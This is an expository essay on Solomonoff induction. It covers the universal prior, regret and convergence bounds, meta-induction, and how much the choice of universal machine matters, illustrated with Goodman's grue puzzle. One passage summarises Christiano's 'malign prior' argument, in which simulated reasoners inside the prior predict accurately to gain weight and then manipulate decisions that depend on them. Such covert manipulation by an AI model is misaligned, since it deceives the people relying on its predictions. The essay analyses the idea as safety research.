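# Arguments from the universal prior, and what remains of them when a practical learning algorithm takes its place

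## Solomonoff induction and the arguments built on it

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. It takes a weighted vote among all the computer programs that could have produced the data so far, giving shorter programs more weight. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) published the idea in 1964. No computer can carry out the method exactly, so it is of interest mostly for the arguments that philosophers and computer scientists base on it. Some of these arguments concern why simple theories deserve more credence than complicated ones, while others concern questions unrelated to forecasting, such as how to define a person in mathematical terms.

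### Priors and conditioning

A prior is a set of probabilities assigned to the possible hypotheses before seeing any data. Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and that the two-headed hypothesis has a prior probability of 1 per cent because such coins are rare. The coin then comes up heads seven times in a row. A fair coin does that with probability 1/128 and a two-headed coin does it every time, so the fair hypothesis now has a weight of 0.99 × 1/128, or about 0.0077, and the two-headed hypothesis has a weight of 0.01. Rescaling these weights to add up to one gives the two-headed hypothesis a probability of about 56 per cent. Conditioning on the data means multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescaling.

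A quicker way to predict the eighth toss is to divide the probability of eight heads in a row (0.0139) by the probability of seven (0.0177), taking both hypotheses together in each case. This gives a 78 per cent probability of another head. Solomonoff induction makes every prediction by a division of this kind. A predictor that averages the forecasts of many hypotheses in this way, each in proportion to its prior weight and its past success, is called a mixture.

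Unlike the coin example, with its two hypotheses and its 1 per cent, real problems don't come with hypotheses and probabilities already given, and the mainstream Bayesian tradition offers little help in choosing them. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes this tradition, which goes back to Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage, as holding that rationality requires coherent probabilities and updating by conditioning but doesn't constrain the prior. Solomonoff proposed one kind of prior for every problem.

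Solomonoff induction requires every problem to be written as a sequence of 0s and 1s that arrives bit by bit. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that this loses nothing important, since one can restate tasks such as classification and regression as sequence prediction. The sequence may be very long. In Arbital's introductory dialogue *Solomonoff induction*, the data for a question about whether Canada will invade the United States are everything the questioner's senses have ever taken in, down to the redundant blue pixels of the sky.

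### Programs and their lengths

A program is a finite list of instructions for a computer and can be written as a string of bits. The theory assumes idealised computers with as much memory and time as they need. Some of these are universal, meaning they can run every program written for any other computer if a suitable translation prefix comes first, much as an emulator lets a laptop run games for an old console.

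Mark Xu's essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) gives an example of such a prefix. Xu invents a variant of the programming language Python in which the programmer must type every letter of code ten times. Writing a long program this way would be tedious, but Python has a command, *exec*, that runs quoted text as code. The programmer can type *exec* once in the repeated-letter style and put an ordinary Python program in quotation marks after it. The awkward language therefore adds only a fixed number of characters, however long the program is.

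The description length of something is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it on a given machine. A million bits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a short description, because a program of a line or two can print them, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. Writers on this subject call a hypothesis simple if it has a short description, though the number of bits depends somewhat on the machine.

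### The universal prior

The universal prior is defined using a universal machine that reads its input one bit at a time, never going back, and writes its output one bit at a time, never erasing. The prior gives each finite sequence x the probability M(x) that the machine's output begins with x when its input bits are chosen by fair coin tosses.

The formula follows from counting. A particular program p with a length of |p| bits turns up at the start of the coin tosses with probability 2^(−|p|): a half for the first bit, a half again for the second, and so on. Call p a minimal program for x if the machine, after reading p, produces output that begins with x, while no shorter initial piece of p is enough for that. Then

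M(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all minimal programs p for x.

The restriction to minimal programs prevents double counting. If p yields x, so does p followed by any further bits, and the sum has already included the coin tosses that those longer strings describe.

After seeing x, the probability that the next bit is 0 is M(x0) / M(x), where x0 means x followed by 0. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the data so far are 0101 and that the machine has just four minimal programs for them. (A real universal machine has infinitely many.)

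| Program | Length | Output | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 01 repeated for ever | 8/64 |
| B | 5 bits | 0101, then 1s for ever | 2/64 |
| C | 6 bits | 0101, then a copy of whatever input bits come next | 1/64 |
| D | 6 bits | 0101, then nothing more, though the machine keeps running | 1/64 |

The weights add up to M(0101) = 12/64. Program A outputs 0 as the next bit, and so does C in the half of the cases where the next coin toss is 0. That makes M(01010) = 17/128, and dividing by 12/64 gives a probability of about 71 per cent for 0. The same calculation for 1 gives 21 per cent.

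The missing 8 per cent belongs to program D, which never prints a fifth bit. Because of programs like D, the probabilities of the two continuations can add up to less than one, so mathematicians call M a semimeasure. One can rescale the two probabilities to add up to one, which here turns 71 per cent into 77. If the fifth bit is 0, programs B and D drop out, and the probability that the sixth is 1, continuing the alternating pattern, rises to 97 per cent.

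Program C amounts to the hypothesis that everything after the fourth bit is random. The universal prior therefore includes hypotheses about chance as well as rigid patterns. Sterkenburg gives a theorem showing that any universal prior can be written as a mixture of probabilistic hypotheses, each with its own weight, so it makes little difference whether one speaks of programs or of hypotheses.

The formula does not include running time. Two programs of the same length get the same weight, even if one prints its answer at once and the other runs for a billion years first. Xu points out the odd consequence that a program that repeats a step an enormous number of times can be shorter, and so count as simpler, than one that repeats it fewer times, if the enormous number is easier to write down.

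### Where the idea came from

Rathmanner and Hutter trace Solomonoff induction to three older ideas. Epicurus, around 300 BC, held that one should keep every theory that agrees with the observations. William of Ockham is associated with the rule that one should prefer the simplest. Bayes and Laplace turned learning from evidence into a calculation, but left open which prior probabilities it should start from.

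By the middle of the twentieth century, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap was developing a formal logic of induction. In 1963 Hilary Putnam published a proof meant to show that no universal method of induction could exist. A year later, Solomonoff's "A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference" proposed one. It put forward several models of prediction, but its mathematics was not fully rigorous. Leonid Levin, a student of Andrey Kolmogorov, supplied the exact framework in 1970 and 1971, including the machines that write without erasing and the semimeasures. Sterkenburg also credits Solomonoff as one of three people who independently thought of measuring complexity by program length. Kolmogorov published his version in 1965 and Gregory Chaitin in 1969.

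### What people argue from it

David Hume asked what justifies drawing conclusions from experience about things not yet experienced. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that Solomonoff induction answers him, because it keeps every hypothesis that fits the data and its predictions provably converge on the right probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data. On their view, it also justifies Ockham's preference for simplicity, since treating each input bit as a fair coin toss gives shorter programs more weight.

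Solomonoff suggested in 1997 that his method could be a "gold standard" for systems that learn, an ideal that real ones approximate. Arbital's dialogue compares it with Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on chess, which explained how to play perfectly given unlimited computing power, 47 years before Deep Blue beat the world champion. The simplest approximation of Solomonoff induction limits the number of computing steps and then raises the limit. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, combines Solomonoff induction with a rule for choosing actions. Sterkenburg cites six papers from 2024 and 2025 that use the theory of Solomonoff induction to help explain modern neural networks.

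A different use of the universal prior is to define things. Suppose someone wants to give an AI system a goal that refers to what a certain person would decide after long reflection, and wants to state the goal in pure mathematics. Christiano (2012) outlined such a goal in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. According to the discussion thread *What is paul-boxing?*, the person is represented in it by "the simplest model consistent with the observed input/output behavior." One collects a long record of what the person perceived and did, conditions a universal prior on it, and uses the resulting predictions to define what the person would do in situations that never came up. Nobody has to run the definition, because an AI system could reason about a program's likely output without executing it, as commenters observed on *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a LessWrong post about the proposal.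 Christiano had already warned in *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011) that if the whole universe has a short description, the best specification of someone's behaviour may consist mainly of that description and isolate nothing about the person.

The same idea is used in anthropics, the study of what to infer from existing as a particular observer in a particular place. A program that outputs one person's observations might simulate a universe from its beginning and then pick out that person's data. Its length is roughly the number of bits needed to specify the laws and starting state, plus the number needed to locate the data. Some writers therefore treat the weight of such a program as a prior probability of being that observer in that world. They hope this will give definite answers in infinite worlds, where one cannot simply count observers.

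Xu takes the title argument of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* from Christiano. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and reasoning beings may evolve in some of those universes. These beings could work out that someone elsewhere uses a universal prior to make important decisions, and could make the part of their universe that the program outputs match that person's data. Once the program had predicted well enough to keep its weight, they could alter its predictions for their own benefit when a decision depended on them. People who know the theory well still disagree about the argument. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth came to give it some credence but kept many reservations.

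### Four ingredients

The universal prior combines at least four components, and one can change any of them while leaving the others mostly unchanged. All of these arguments appeal to it as if it were a single thing.

The most conspicuous feature of the universal prior is its breadth. Its hypotheses include every computable process, even those nobody has thought of. Arbital's dialogue remarks that the mixture contains an exact copy of the mathematician Terence Tao, which makes it possible to prove theorems about its performance relative to his. Breadth matters because it makes it easier to grant realizability, the assumption that the process generating the data is among the learner's hypotheses. A learner that considers only biased coins lacks this breadth, however well it weighs them against each other.

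The choice of weights is separate from the choice of which programs to include. For a given machine, the universal prior halves a program's weight for each additional bit of length. Someone could instead choose the machine's input bits by flipping a coin that lands on 0 a million times as often as on 1. Every program would still be included, but their relative weights would change enormously.

Solomonoff induction updates exactly. In the small example above, program A began with four times the weight of program B and would have kept that advantage for as long as both matched the data. Only evidence changes the odds, and a hypothesis with a tiny weight remains available in case later data favour it. A learner that keeps only its current best guess and revises it after each mistake may start from the same hypotheses and weights but reach a different conclusion.

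Unlimited computation is the last of the four. Program D never outputs a fifth bit, and no general procedure can identify all such programs in advance. Slow programs keep their full weight in the sum, so any time limit would leave out some programs that belong in it.

A practical learner, meaning a learning algorithm that can run on existing computers, differs from Solomonoff induction on all four points. The most important example today is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Engineers train it by gradient descent, which means repeatedly measuring the network's error on examples and shifting all the numbers slightly in the direction that reduces it. The network's design limits which functions it can represent. The starting values and the training procedure make some of those functions easier to reach than others, although nobody has written down a prior.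 Training stops when the budget runs out, and it produces one setting of the numbers rather than a weighted mixture of hypotheses.

So for each argument, we need to ask which of the four ingredients its premises need, and whether a practical learner can supply those ingredients or substitutes that would support the same conclusion.

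## Why a mixture of hypotheses predicts well

The case for treating Solomonoff induction as an ideal rests largely on a guarantee about its predictions. The proof is a few lines long and also applies to much simpler mixtures of hypotheses.

### The regret bound

The guarantee concerns log loss, a penalty for each prediction equal to minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome. A predictor that gave the outcome a probability of 1/2 loses one bit, and one that gave it 1/4 loses two. The loss is zero if the predictor gave the outcome a probability of 1, and infinite if it gave a probability of 0. A predictor's regret against a rival is its total loss minus the rival's total loss on the same data.

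The probability P(x) that a predictor gives to a whole sequence x is the product of the probabilities it gives to the successive bits. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, so the predictor's total loss is −log₂ P(x).

Now number the hypotheses 1, 2, 3 and so on. Hypothesis i has the prior weight w(i) and gives x the probability Pᵢ(x). The mixture's probability for x is the weighted sum

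P(x) = w(1)P₁(x) + w(2)P₂(x) + w(3)P₃(x) + …

None of the terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them:

P(x) ≥ w(i)Pᵢ(x).

Mathematicians call this property domination. The mixture gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any one of its hypotheses gives it. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

−log₂ P(x) ≤ −log₂ w(i) − log₂ Pᵢ(x).

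The left side is the mixture's total loss, and the last term on the right is the total loss of hypothesis i. Moving that term to the left gives

regret against hypothesis i ≤ −log₂ w(i).

This is the whole proof, as Sterkenburg presents it. The bound is the same for every sequence, however long. If a hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1024, the mixture will never fall more than 10 bits behind it, even after a trillion predictions.

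The argument needs only a countable class of hypotheses, meaning one whose members can be put in a numbered list, and a positive weight for each, with the weights adding up to no more than one. It doesn't use programs, description lengths or simplicity. A forecaster who gave equal weights to a million weather models would finish at most 20 bits behind the best of them. An infinite list needs unequal weights, such as 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and in general 1/(i(i+1)) for the i-th hypothesis. With these weights, the forecaster would finish at most about 40 bits behind the millionth hypothesis.

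The restriction to countable classes matters. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) describes a class, necessarily uncountable, on which some predictor's regret per symbol goes to zero, while every Bayesian mixture has twice that predictor's loss on some of the data. Depending on a parameter of the construction, the mixture's loss can be as high as that of random guessing.

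### A worked example

Suppose there are three hypotheses: the bits come from a fair coin (weight 1/2), every bit is 1 (weight 1/4), or the bits alternate as 1010 and so on (weight 1/4). The data turn out to be 1111. The fair coin gives this sequence a probability of 1/16, "always 1" gives it 1, and the alternating hypothesis gives it 0. The mixture's probability is therefore

P(1111) = 1/2 × 1/16 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 9/32.

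"Always 1" accounts for eight of those nine parts, so its posterior probability (its probability given the data) is 8/9. The fair coin has the remaining 1/9. The probability of another 1 is therefore 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18.

| Data so far | Mixture's probability for 1 | Loss in bits if a 1 comes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 5/6 | 0.26 |
| 111 | 9/10 | 0.15 |
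| 1111 | 17/18 | 0.08 |

The losses on the first four bits add up to 1.83 bits, which is −log₂(9/32). "Always 1" has zero loss, so the mixture's regret against it is also 1.83 bits, within the bound of −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. More than half of the loss comes on the second bit, when the alternating hypothesis has a third of the weight. If the 1s continue forever, the regret approaches 2 bits without reaching it. The fair coin has lost 4 bits, 2.17 more than the mixture.

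The bound also holds on data that none of the three hypotheses describes. Suppose the sequence repeats 110 indefinitely. By the third bit, both rigid hypotheses have been ruled out and only the fair coin remains, so the mixture gives every later bit a probability of 1/2. From then on, its total loss stays exactly one bit above the fair coin's, as the bound allows, even though the pattern is obvious.

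### Reliability and optimality

A mixture can keep its guarantee and still predict badly if everything in it predicts badly. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, distinguishes two properties one might want in a predictor, reliability and optimality. A reliable predictor does not do much worse than someone who knew the process generating the data, whatever that process is. An optimal predictor does not do much worse than any other available method, whatever data arrive.

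Optimality in log loss, relative to the hypotheses in the mixture, is just the regret bound, which requires no assumption about where the data come from. Reliability requires realizability, meaning that one of the hypotheses in the class really does generate the data. The mixture's predictions then converge to that hypothesis's predictions with probability 1. Sterkenburg derives this from a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which needs only that the mixture gives a positive probability to every event to which the true hypothesis gives one. The mixture meets this condition if it gives the true hypothesis any positive weight.

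The true hypothesis's weight affects how fast the mixture's predictions converge. In *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, Hutter averages the mixture's regret over all the data that the true hypothesis might generate. This average splits into one term per prediction, the mixture's expected extra loss at that step. No term can be negative, because no predictor can do better on average than the true probabilities. Even over infinitely many predictions, the terms add up to at most minus the logarithm of the true hypothesis's weight, so they must shrink towards zero. Each term also limits the squared gap between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones.

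For binary data, Solomonoff showed that the squared differences between the mixture's probability for the next bit and the true probability have an expected sum of at most ½ ln(1/w), where w is the weight of the true hypothesis and ln is the natural logarithm. If the fair coin in the example is the true hypothesis, the mixture's probability will therefore be wrong by 0.1 or more fewer than 35 times on average, even over an infinite sequence. If the true hypothesis has a weight of 2^(−100), that limit rises only to about 3,500. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, prove a similar bound for another measure of distance and show that the chance of the sum exceeding the bound by a large margin falls exponentially with the margin.

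Convergence in this sense still allows large errors about rare events. Hutter gives an example with just two hypotheses. The true one gives the bit at step t a probability of 1/(2t³) of being 1, and the false one gives it 1/(2t²). There is a real chance that every bit will be 0, in which case the false hypothesis never loses all its weight. Both probabilities go to zero, so the gap between the mixture and the truth vanishes. But the mixture overestimates the chance of a 1 by a factor that grows in proportion to t. Someone for whom a single 1 would be a disaster might care more about the factor than the gap. (For the bits that actually occur, the ratio does tend to 1.)

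The mixture also predicts well when the penalty is one point per wrong guess. Suppose someone who knew the true hypothesis would expect to make L mistakes. Hutter shows that someone guessing from the mixture should expect at most 2D + 2√(LD) more, where D = ln(1/w). With a weight of 1/4 and L = 1,000, that is at most about 77 extra mistakes. The number of extra mistakes can keep growing with L, but it becomes a negligible share of the total. If the true hypothesis is deterministic, L is zero, and with the same weight the expected total is fewer than three mistakes, however long the sequence. These bounds are for averages over data from a true hypothesis in the class, whereas the log-loss bound holds on each individual sequence.

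### Experts and meta-induction

Computer scientists who study prediction with expert advice don't assume that any hypothesis is true. A learner has a pool of experts, which may be algorithms or people and may use any method to predict. In each round the learner sees all their predictions, makes its own, and then finds out what happened. The aim is to do nearly as well as the best expert, whatever the sequence of events.

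The simplest strategy, which Rathmanner and Hutter call "follow the leader", copies whichever expert has the best record so far. It can fail badly. Suppose one expert always predicts 0, another always predicts 1, and each event turns out to be the opposite of what the learner predicts. The learner is then wrong every time, while at least one of the experts is right at least half the time. Every deterministic strategy that has to answer 0 or 1 faces the same problem.

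Allowing predictions between 0 and 1 removes it, because the learner can then average the experts' predictions, giving more weight to experts with better records. *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2019) reviews the resulting bounds. They apply to convex loss functions, for which the loss of an averaged prediction is never more than the average of the individual losses. If the loss function is also bounded, the learner's extra loss per round after n rounds with K experts is at most roughly √(ln K / n). For log loss and some others, the bound is about (ln K)/n. With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, these come to about 0.026 and 0.0007. The smaller figure is the regret bound from the beginning of this section, calculated with equal weights of 1/K and natural logarithms instead of base 2, then divided by n.

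The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses these results to answer Hume. Defending induction by its past success is circular, because that defence is itself an induction. In the 1930s Hans Reichenbach argued instead that induction will succeed if any method will. His inductive rule estimates the long-run frequency of an event by its frequency to date, and he claimed that where no long-run frequency exists, no method can succeed. That last claim is false. In the sequence of one 0, then two 1s, then four 0s, then eight 1s, and so on, the frequency of 1s never settles down, yet anyone who knows the pattern can predict every bit.

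Schurz applies induction to methods instead of events, and calls this meta-induction. His argument in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (2024) has two steps. The first is a mathematical result that a suitable weighted average of the accessible methods will do about as well as the best of them, whatever the world is like. The second is the empirical claim that ordinary induction has a much better record than its rivals, such as prophecy, so someone who follows the weighted average should now favour ordinary induction. Schurz denies that this is circular, because the mathematics justifies trusting track records without any appeal to past success. In his view, inaccessible methods don't count against the argument, because nobody could have used them.

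Sterkenburg concludes that the argument comes "remarkably close to its grand aim", with two qualifications. It has to assume that something like a scientific method exists and has been significantly more successful than the alternatives. It also justifies following that method only for now, because the weighted average would drift away from the method if it started to fail. In a 2024 paper, Schurz responds to a later version of this objection with a meta-inductive method intended to justify general laws as well as the next prediction.

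Another problem is that the bounds above compare the learner with a fixed set of experts, but people keep inventing new methods. Sterkenburg (2019), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction: The Pool of Strategies*, argues that Schurz needs a kind of optimality that can cope with a growing pool. Even so, meta-induction goes a long way towards answering Hume using only a finite pool and no universal prior. If computers can run the experts, they can also compute the average.

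### Random sequences where convergence fails

The theorem guarantees convergence with probability 1, but not on every sequence. A fair coin could land heads forever, and the mixture in the worked example would then assign heads a probability approaching 1, although the true probability is 1/2. Such a sequence has probability zero and doesn't look random, so one might hope that convergence holds at least on every sequence that looks random.

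Per Martin-Löf made the notion precise in 1966 by defining a sequence as random, relative to some process, if it passes every statistical test that a computer could carry out. Leonid Levin later found an equivalent definition in terms of the universal prior. A sequence is random relative to a fair coin if the universal prior never gives its first n bits more than some fixed multiple of 2^(−n). In terms of log loss, the universal prior's total loss is never more than a fixed number of bits below the coin's. Several researchers tried to prove that the universal prior's predictions on such a sequence settle at 1/2, and at least two published proofs contained errors.

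Hutter and Muchnik found a counterexample. They build a sequence one bit at a time. At step n they append a 0 if a universal prior gives the lengthened sequence a probability of at most 2^(−n), and a 1 otherwise. This rule keeps the prior's probability for the first n bits at or below 2^(−n) for every n, so the sequence is random. No program can compute the sequence, but a program can produce approximations that approach it from one side in dictionary order.

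Next they define a hypothesis that spreads its probability evenly over all the sequences that come earlier in dictionary order. Whenever the constructed sequence continues with a 0, a 1 in its place would come later in the order, so this hypothesis gives the 0 a probability of 1. They then mix this hypothesis, weighted 8/9, with a universal prior, weighted 1/9. The mixture is also a universal prior, because it dominates everything that the original one did. Yet wherever the sequence has a 0 followed by a 1, which keeps happening at a substantial fraction of positions, the mixture gives the 0 a probability of at least 2/3 instead of 1/2.

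The regret bound still holds. At each of those positions, the combination's loss is at least 0.4 bits lower than the fair coin's. But the sequence is random, so the total gain can't grow without limit, and the combination must lose almost all of it at other positions. Its total loss stays within a constant of the fair coin's, but its predictions never converge to the fair coin's. Optimality in log loss therefore doesn't imply convergence, even when the competing hypothesis is as simple as a fair coin.

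Hutter and Muchnik proved this only for some universal priors, and *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) still listed it as possible that others were exceptions. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, reports that Tor Lattimore and Hutter largely closed this gap in 2015 by showing that for every universal mixture there is a random sequence on which the mixture's probabilities for the two possible values of the next bit do not both converge to 1/2. Saarinen extends the 2007 result from the fair coin to any computable process whose next-bit probabilities all stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1.

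This should not trouble a forecaster much, because the bad sequences together have probability zero. Oddly, though, a narrower class of hypotheses does better on this point. Hutter and Muchnik also show that a mixture of all computable probability measures, meaning hypotheses whose probabilities for the next bit always add up to one, converges on every random sequence. Solomonoff's class includes these measures as well as hypotheses that may stop producing output, like program D in the previous section.

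### What Solomonoff's choice adds

Apart from that exception, the positive results so far hold for any countable class. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* discusses several such classes, including Markov processes, in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the last few. A mixture of a countable list of Markov processes has the same regret bound and convergence theorem as Solomonoff's mixture, provided the true process is on the list. Solomonoff's list is just much longer, and it is still countable because programs are finite strings of bits.

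Sterkenburg argues that a universal prior's predictions converge because of domination, and that the preference for short programs, or Ockham's razor, adds nothing to this explanation. The universal priors form the same family whatever the odds of the coin that supplies the machine's input, so feeding one universal machine with a heavily biased coin gives the same prior as feeding some other universal machine with a fair one. With the biased coin, a program's weight no longer depends on its length alone, yet the predictions are identical.

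The weights determine the size of the regret bound. Under the universal prior, the bound for a hypothesis is roughly its description length in bits, plus a constant that depends on the machine. Hutter and Muchnik point out that no other prior in Solomonoff's class can improve on a universal one by more than a constant factor in probability. That factor amounts to a constant number of bits, which affects only how long the mixture takes to catch up. Whether its predictions converge on the truth depends on whether the true process is in the class. If a mixture of Markov processes is used to predict some other kind of process, its regret bound still holds, but its predictions are no longer guaranteed to converge. Solomonoff's contribution was to make the class so large that one hardly needs to know anything about the process beforehand.

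## How much depends on the choice of universal machine

A hypothesis has a description length only relative to a particular machine, and Solomonoff's theory doesn't specify which universal machine to use. Its defenders usually reply that the choice hardly matters, citing a theorem that limits how much a predictor can lose over a long run of data by starting with the wrong machine. The theorem is much less useful for a single prediction that has to be made now, and almost useless when the data will never bear on the question.

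### The invariance theorem

Write K_U(x) for the description length of a sequence x on a universal machine U, and take a second universal machine V. Because U is universal, some translation prefix t makes it imitate V. Given t followed by any program p, U produces the output that V would produce from p alone. If p is V's shortest program for x, then t followed by p is a program for x on U, though perhaps not the shortest. Therefore

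K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |t|.

V also has a prefix for imitating U, so the same reasoning gives the reverse inequality with the length of that prefix. The two description lengths of any x therefore differ by at most the length of the longer prefix, a result called the invariance theorem.

The priors of the two machines obey a similar rule. When coin tosses supply U's input, they begin with t with a probability of 2^(−|t|), and U then treats the remaining tosses exactly as V would. Hence

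M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−|t|) × M_V(x).

This is domination again, with V's whole prior taking the place of a single hypothesis. A predictor that uses U will never fall more than |t| bits behind one that uses V. If the prefix is 1,000 bits long and there are a million bits of data, the predictor that uses U falls behind by an average of at most a thousandth of a bit per prediction. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a similar guarantee for sequences that a program generates without randomness. The number of wrong guesses is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's description length, so changing the machine changes that limit only by a constant.

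### Constants of any size

The theorem applies to two machines fixed before the data grow. Sterkenburg points out that if one starts with a particular sequence and picks the machines afterwards, the gap between its description lengths on the two machines can be as large as one likes, and so can the ratio between the probabilities that the two priors give it.

Suppose x is a record of a million coin tosses, with no description on U much shorter than a million bits. We can build a machine V that begins by reading one bit. If the bit is 1, V prints x. If it is 0, V runs the rest of its input as U would. V is universal, since the prefix 0 makes it behave like U. But x has a one-bit description on V, so V's prior gives x a probability of at least 1/2.

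Predicting with this absurd machine, V, instead of U adds at most one bit to the total regret, because V's prior gives any data at least half the probability that U's prior gives them. A regret bound therefore gives no reason to reject a machine that somebody has rigged to favour a pet hypothesis.

Other machines cause far larger losses. One example prints only 0s unless its first billion input bits are all 1s, in which case it runs the rest of the input as U would. This machine is also universal, but a predictor using it is practically certain that every bit will be 0. If the first bit is 1, the predictor loses about a billion bits on that one prediction, and afterwards it predicts exactly as U's prior would. The invariance theorem still holds, because a billion is a constant.

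### Green emeralds

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a puzzle that shows why a constant can matter. In one version, an emerald is "grue" if it is among the first 1,000 examined and is green, or if it is examined later and is blue. Every green emerald among the first 1,000 is therefore also grue. The puzzle is why, after seeing 1,000 green emeralds, anyone should expect the next one to be green rather than grue, which would make it blue.

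An obvious answer is that the grue hypothesis is more complicated, which is true on some machines and false on others. Suppose two universal machines give these description lengths:

| Hypothesis | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Always green | 10 bits | 30 bits |
| Green up to emerald 1,000, then blue | 30 bits | 10 bits |

Machine A's prior favours "always green" over the grue hypothesis by 2^(−10) to 2^(−30), which is 2^20 to 1, or about a million to one. Machine B's prior favours the grue hypothesis by the same odds. Suppose we then observe 1,000 emeralds, all green. Both hypotheses gave each of these observations a probability of 1, so conditioning on them doesn't change the odds. Counting only these two hypotheses, a predictor using machine A assigns a probability of 99.9999 per cent to the next emerald being green, and one using machine B assigns the same probability to its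 being blue.

A 20-bit translator would be short, less than three characters of ordinary text, but a difference of 20 bits is enough to reverse odds of a million to one.

Goodman argued that whether a hypothesis has to mention a number depends on which words one starts with. The grue hypothesis mentions one and "always green" doesn't, but only because we start with "green" and "blue". Let "bleen" mean blue up to emerald 1,000 and green afterwards. Machine B is a computer for a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen". Such a speaker would describe a steady run of green emeralds as grue up to number 1,000 and bleen from then on, and would think this the complicated hypothesis.

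The regret bound gives defenders a better answer. On machine B "always green" has a weight of 2^(−30), so if every emerald is green, the predictor's total loss can't exceed 30 bits. It loses at least one bit each time it gives green a probability of 1/2 or less, so it can do that at most 30 times, however many emeralds it sees. Machine B may favour a switch at emerald 1,000 and another at 2,000, but it can't favour a switch at every number, because the weights would add up to more than one.

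This is a good answer to the question of whether induction will work eventually. But it gives no information about when the mistakes will come, which someone who has to bet on emerald 1,001 needs to know.

More data reduces the effect of the choice of machine only where the hypotheses make different predictions about that data. Defenders can also point out that someone who takes in ten megabytes a second for thirty years has nearly 10^17 bits to condition on, far more than the length of any translator between ordinary programming languages. But the hypothesis that things go on as before until tomorrow, and then change, fits all 10^17 bits as well as its rivals do, so its odds against them are still the prior odds, which depend on the machine.

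### What simplicity adds

Choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing weights for hypotheses. Sterkenburg states this as a representation theorem, which draws on his own work and on Wood, Sunehag and Hutter's *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011). One way to define a prior is to feed a universal machine with fair coin tosses, the biased coin mentioned earlier, or any other computable random source that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. Another is to list all the hypotheses in Solomonoff's class, give each a positive weight by any computable rule, and take the weighted average. According to the theorem, each of these random sources yields the same family of priors as the weighted averages do, subject to some technical conditions on the machines and the list.

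A lemma in Leike and Hutter shows how much freedom this leaves. Mixing any universal prior with any hypothesis in the class gives another universal prior, whatever the proportions, as long as the original prior's share isn't zero. Someone could put 99.9 per cent of the weight on the grue hypothesis and spread the rest over everything else in the usual way. By the representation theorem, some machine fed with fair coin tosses has this prior. The grue hypothesis looks simple on that machine only because someone chose the machine to match the weight.

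The theorem undercuts Rathmanner and Hutter's justification of Ockham's razor, because fair coin tosses are only one of the input sources that give the same priors. Sterkenburg adds that any probability distribution corresponds to some way of assigning description lengths, with shorter descriptions for more likely things. So calling a hypothesis simple is no more objective than calling it probable, because simplicity depends on the choice of language and probability on the choice of distribution.

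In one sense, every prior has to favour short programs. At most a million programs can each have a probability of one in a million or more, since otherwise the total would exceed one. Beyond some length, then, every program must have a probability below one in a million, and the same goes for any other positive threshold.

The argument proves very little. It allows a prior that favours longer programs over shorter ones up to a length of a billion bits and declines only after that. It would apply just as well if one shuffled the universal prior's weights among the programs at random. It follows from the fact that infinitely many programs must share a finite total weight, and has no particular connection with what scientists mean by a simple theory.

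### The search for a natural machine

The problem would go away if one machine were the natural choice. People who reason informally about universal priors usually imagine something like a Python interpreter and ask which hypothesis would take fewer lines of code. The awkward machines above look contrived by comparison, but if "contrived" means "needs a long description", the length of that description also depends on the choice of machine.

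The universal prior was attractive partly because it offered a definition of simplicity. Some people hope that simplicity is objective, so that all sufficiently intelligent beings would agree on it whatever their computers were like. They may be right, but the definition of simplicity would then have to come from somewhere other than the prior.

Another defence is that the known laws of physics seem to fit into a fairly short program in an ordinary programming language, which might be a reason to start from such a language. But a prior should come before the evidence. A milder version of the defence works better. Someone who started with an odd machine and saw the same evidence might by now give most of the weight to programs that begin by imitating an ordinary language, so starting with that language is a shortcut. I think this is right for questions on which past evidence bears, but it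 doesn't help with emerald 1,001, because a program that imitates an ordinary language only until tomorrow also fits that evidence.

The most ambitious attempt is Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), which tries to derive weights for the machines from how they emulate one another. After reading a random bit, a machine may behave like a different machine from then on, as V above behaves like U after reading a 0. Further random bits produce a random walk from machine to machine. Contrived machines should be hard to reach on this walk, because few inputs lead to them. If the walk had a stationary distribution, meaning probabilities for the machines that stay the same from one step to the next, those probabilities would be natural weights that don't depend on the choice of starting machine.

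The walk has no stationary distribution because it is transient, which means that it eventually leaves each computer and never returns. Some restricted sets of computers do have a stationary distribution, but Müller shows that none of these sets is the natural one, because relabelling the outputs of every computer in a set in the same way gives another set that qualifies equally well. Goodman's puzzle relies on such a relabelling, which swaps "green" and "blue" from emerald 1,001 onwards. Müller argues that any other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will meet the same ambiguity.

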